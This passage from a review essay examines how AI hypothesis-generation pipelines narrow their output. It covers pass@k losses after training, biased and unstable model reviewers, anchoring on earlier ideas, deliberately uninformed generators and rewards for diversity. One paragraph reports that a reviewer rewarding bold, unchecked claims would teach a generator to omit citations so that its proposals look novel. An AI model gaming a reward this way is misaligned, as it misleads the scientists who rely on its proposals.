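Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, doubts many of the reported losses. Base models tend to write longer answers, so a length limit cuts off more of them, which can hide a loss or make one appear where there is none. Yang tested nine public models at the usual length limits and found only one statistically supported crossover, which was no longer significant after correction for testing nine models. With a much longer limit and 1,060 new problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model between about 10 and 60 attempts, but two models with 7 billion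 parameters did not.

The real losses came from a small minority of problems. The base model had solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts, but after training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Most hard problems improved, but on 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Even when Yang supplied the beginning of a correct solution, the model usually failed to recover. A verifier would reject the wrong answer every time, but the generator would not produce a different one.

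Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used number puzzles, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, to find where in a solution the loss occurs. A program can list every solution to such a puzzle. Between an early and a late stage of one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of all solutions found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

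The trained model no longer started the missing solutions, though it could often still complete them. When Zhou and Li gave it only an opening such as "Let me try: 4 ×", the share of attempts that reached a solution through that opening rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. Prompts asking for different methods didn't restore the lost variety. Blending some of the model's later layers with those from an earlier stage of training increased the share of solutions found by 37%, with no loss of accuracy.

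These experiments used problems with known answers and mostly small models, so they don't show how much a generator of scientific hypotheses would lose. But they suggest that a laboratory with a strict verifier that is easy to run should judge a generator by how many different correct candidates it produces over many attempts. A 2% loss would matter a great deal if it included the only correct mechanism for the disease.

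### Reviewers and tournaments

Most scientific pipelines use a model's assessments to filter hypotheses before any experiment. In *CytoCoScientist* (2026), a system for biological research, a model compares hypotheses in pairs, and only the top four in each round are tested against patient data. *EvoScientist* (2026) describes a system that uses reviews to generate ideas as well as filter them. It stores each idea with its review, generates refined versions in response, and keeps the top three after a tournament.

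Reviewers' mild preference for conventional proposals can compound over several rounds. Suppose half of a system's proposals are unconventional, reviewers keep 60% of the conventional ones and 40% of the unconventional ones, and each new round has the same mix as the survivors of the last. After five rounds, about 88% of the proposals will be conventional, even though no experiment has produced evidence against the unconventional ones.

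It's less clear that model reviewers prefer familiar ideas. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that they avoid calling ideas either "not novel" or "highly novel", and *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) also reports a bias towards medium ratings. This bias would give exceptional, ordinary and derivative ideas similar scores, which would hurt the exceptional ones but help the derivative ones. The method in *Think-Probe-Respond* reads a judgment from the model's internal activity and bases the final answer on it, which improved novelty judgments by 22.3% over strong baselines.

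Model reviewers may instead favour ideas that resemble a model's own. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI-generated hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 and the scientists' own hypotheses 4.36, a difference that the scientists' judgments did not support. A generator that learned from such a reviewer could move away from human specialists' ideas without becoming more original.

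The verdicts are also unstable. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that changes to the set-up, such as telling the model that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel, could reverse its verdict on more than half of identical pairs. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, a model reviewer marked an idea down for citing earlier work and gave more credit for novelty to bolder, unchecked claims. A generator rewarded this way would learn to leave out citations, which makes a proposal look more novel without changing the idea.

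### Earlier ideas in the prompt

Many pipelines show the generator its earlier ideas, or critiques of them, before asking for more. The next ideas may stay close to what the model has just read. One precaution is to generate ideas in parallel, without showing the model the others.

Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, tested several ways of doing this with three recent models. The models wrote short stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, 150 answers at a time. Telling the model in each independent attempt to write something that stood out from other likely answers increased diversity and used only about 10% more text. In a stronger method, the model first listed five broad directions in one planning step, then generated 30 answers in each. For the drug question, the directions might include immune cells, energy supply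 and blood flow.

Showing the model earlier answers did not always narrow its output. When GPT-5.4 was given a different small group of earlier answers on each attempt and had to depart from them, its answers became about as diverse as with the five directions. But this required 3.7 times as much text as the simplest method, compared with 1.6 times for the directions. Using the same three earlier answers for every attempt worked less well. This suggests that a pipeline should not use the same examples for every attempt, even as examples of what to avoid. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test critiques, and they measured quality with automatic scores on creative tasks, not scientific ones.

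Generating hypotheses in separate attempts can't remove the similarities that models share from training. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports a test in which models generated ten hypotheses extending each of a set of materials science papers. Using ten different models instead of one raised the effective number of distinct hypotheses only from 2.9 to 3.6.

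### Generators that know less

Another way to get different ideas is to use a generator that lacks knowledge of the standard ones. In *The Value of Not Knowing*, D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) removed a topic from a small model's training data, or used further training to partly erase it from a somewhat larger one. They then asked each model to solve problems on that topic. A much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted as a mentor and developed each idea into a concrete proposal.

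For dental hygiene, ordinary small models suggested ideas such as adding Bluetooth to a toothbrush. A model that had never read about the subject proposed a "tongue stone", which the user pushes around the mouth with the tongue to clean the teeth. The mentor added a porous coating containing a mineral found in teeth. Before the mentor's changes, the uninformed model's ideas scored higher than the ordinary models' ideas for novelty but lower for feasibility. Afterward, they were still more novel and about as feasible. Telling an ordinary model to pretend it knew nothing about the subject did not work as well.

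For the larger, 7-billion-parameter models, novelty rose on three of four topics. The exception was backpropagation, a method for training neural networks, which may have been too difficult for a model of that size. Another model gave all the scores, so the problems with model judgments of novelty apply here too. The comparison was with ideas that began in ordinary small models, so it doesn't show that an uninformed small model and a mentor together do better than the mentor alone.

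Unless D'Ambrosio and colleagues told the mentor to follow the original idea, it steered towards conventional approaches or substituted a proposal of its own, so they also scored how faithful each final proposal was to the original. A pipeline that asks a knowledgeable model to improve its hypotheses could lose unusual ones at this step even if no reviewer rejects them.

### Questions that are easy to check

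Verification can also influence which hypotheses a system generates. *CytoCoScientist* includes testability in its ranking, and it can test a prediction only if the patient data contain the necessary comparison. Peirce's economy of research supports starting with tests that need few resources. But if the system learns only from completed tests, it will receive rewards only for mechanisms that the data cover. For the nerve disease, it might generate more and more hypotheses about genes in a public database and stop generating hypotheses about slow processes that only a ten-year study could detect.

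A system can drift toward hypotheses that are cheap to test even when its reviewers have no bias. A laboratory could guard against this by recording why each hypothesis went untested, so that "too expensive to test" isn't read as "unlikely" in a later round. It could also rank cheap and expensive questions separately and reserve some of its budget for the expensive ones.

### The case for early criticism

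Delaying all criticism until the end would also have drawbacks. Evolutionary systems such as FunSearch use scores to decide which programs to build on, and without them would sample almost at random. Banerjee and colleagues found in their experiments that Chain of Verification, which makes a model question its own draft, mostly increased divergent creativity.

Research on human groups also gives some support to early criticism. The advertising executive Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, told groups to defer judgment because people who expect criticism may keep unusual ideas to themselves. In 2004, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested this rule in the United States and France. They gave some groups the usual instructions not to criticise, encouraged others to debate and criticise, and gave a control group neither instruction. Debate did not reduce the number of ideas. D'Ambrosio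 and colleagues also cite Nemeth's work from the 1980s, in which hearing a persistent minority view led people to find correct solutions that the minority had not suggested.

These findings may not carry over to AI systems. People bring different knowledge to a debate, whereas a model reviewing another model's ideas may mostly repeat the view they both learned. Osborn's reason for deferring judgment doesn't obviously apply to a model either. Criticism affects a model's later proposals through the text in its prompt or through training, so the content of the criticism matters more than whether it comes early. An objection such as "the drug cannot reach the brain" gives the generator a specific problem to solve, while "reviewers will find this implausible" mainly pushes it toward more ordinary proposals.

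### Rewarding difference and testing low-ranked ideas

A developer can counter narrowing by rewarding a generator for difference as well as quality, but the result depends on how difference is measured. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) asked models to recommend a city to visit. A model trained only for quality kept recommending the same one. When they also rewarded the average distance in meaning between answers, the model mostly alternated between two cities, because two widely separated groups of answers already give a high average. They got a much wider range by representing each answer's meaning as a vector and rewarding the volume that the vectors span, which is zero if any two are the same.

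Rewarding difference alone would encourage nonsense, so early criticism is useful here as well. The method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards difference only in answers above a quality threshold, which depends on how well the original model answers the same prompt. The model writes under several numbered roles, and an answer gets a higher reward the more it differs from the most similar answer by another role. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. On creative writing and scientific ideation tasks, a measure of diversity rose by about 156%, while average accuracy on general tests rose by 10.3 percentage points. Without the role numbers, the model answers in its usual way.

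A pipeline can apply the same principle without retraining the model by keeping the best candidate in each of several categories. The best proposal about blood flow would then stay available for further work even if ten proposals about immune cells outscored it.

The laboratory could also reserve some of its tests for low-ranked candidates. In the earlier example, a ranking put 15 of 20 true hypotheses among the top 200 of 1,000. Suppose the laboratory can run 200 tests and uses 20 on random picks from the other 800, which contain only five true hypotheses. Those 20 tests would include a true hypothesis about once in eight rounds. If they were used within the top 200 instead, they would include about 1.5 true hypotheses per round, assuming the true ones were spread evenly there.

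With a ranking that good, the reserve greatly reduces the number of successful hypotheses the laboratory finds. If the ranking is no better than chance, the reserve doesn't reduce that number, and over many rounds the laboratory would learn from it that the ranking is useless. Si and colleagues found that experts' scores for research ideas were mostly only weakly related to the scores given after the experiments, so the reserve may lose few successes where a ranking depends on similar impressions. The laboratory could start with a larger reserve and reduce it as evidence accumulates that low-ranked hypotheses fail more often.
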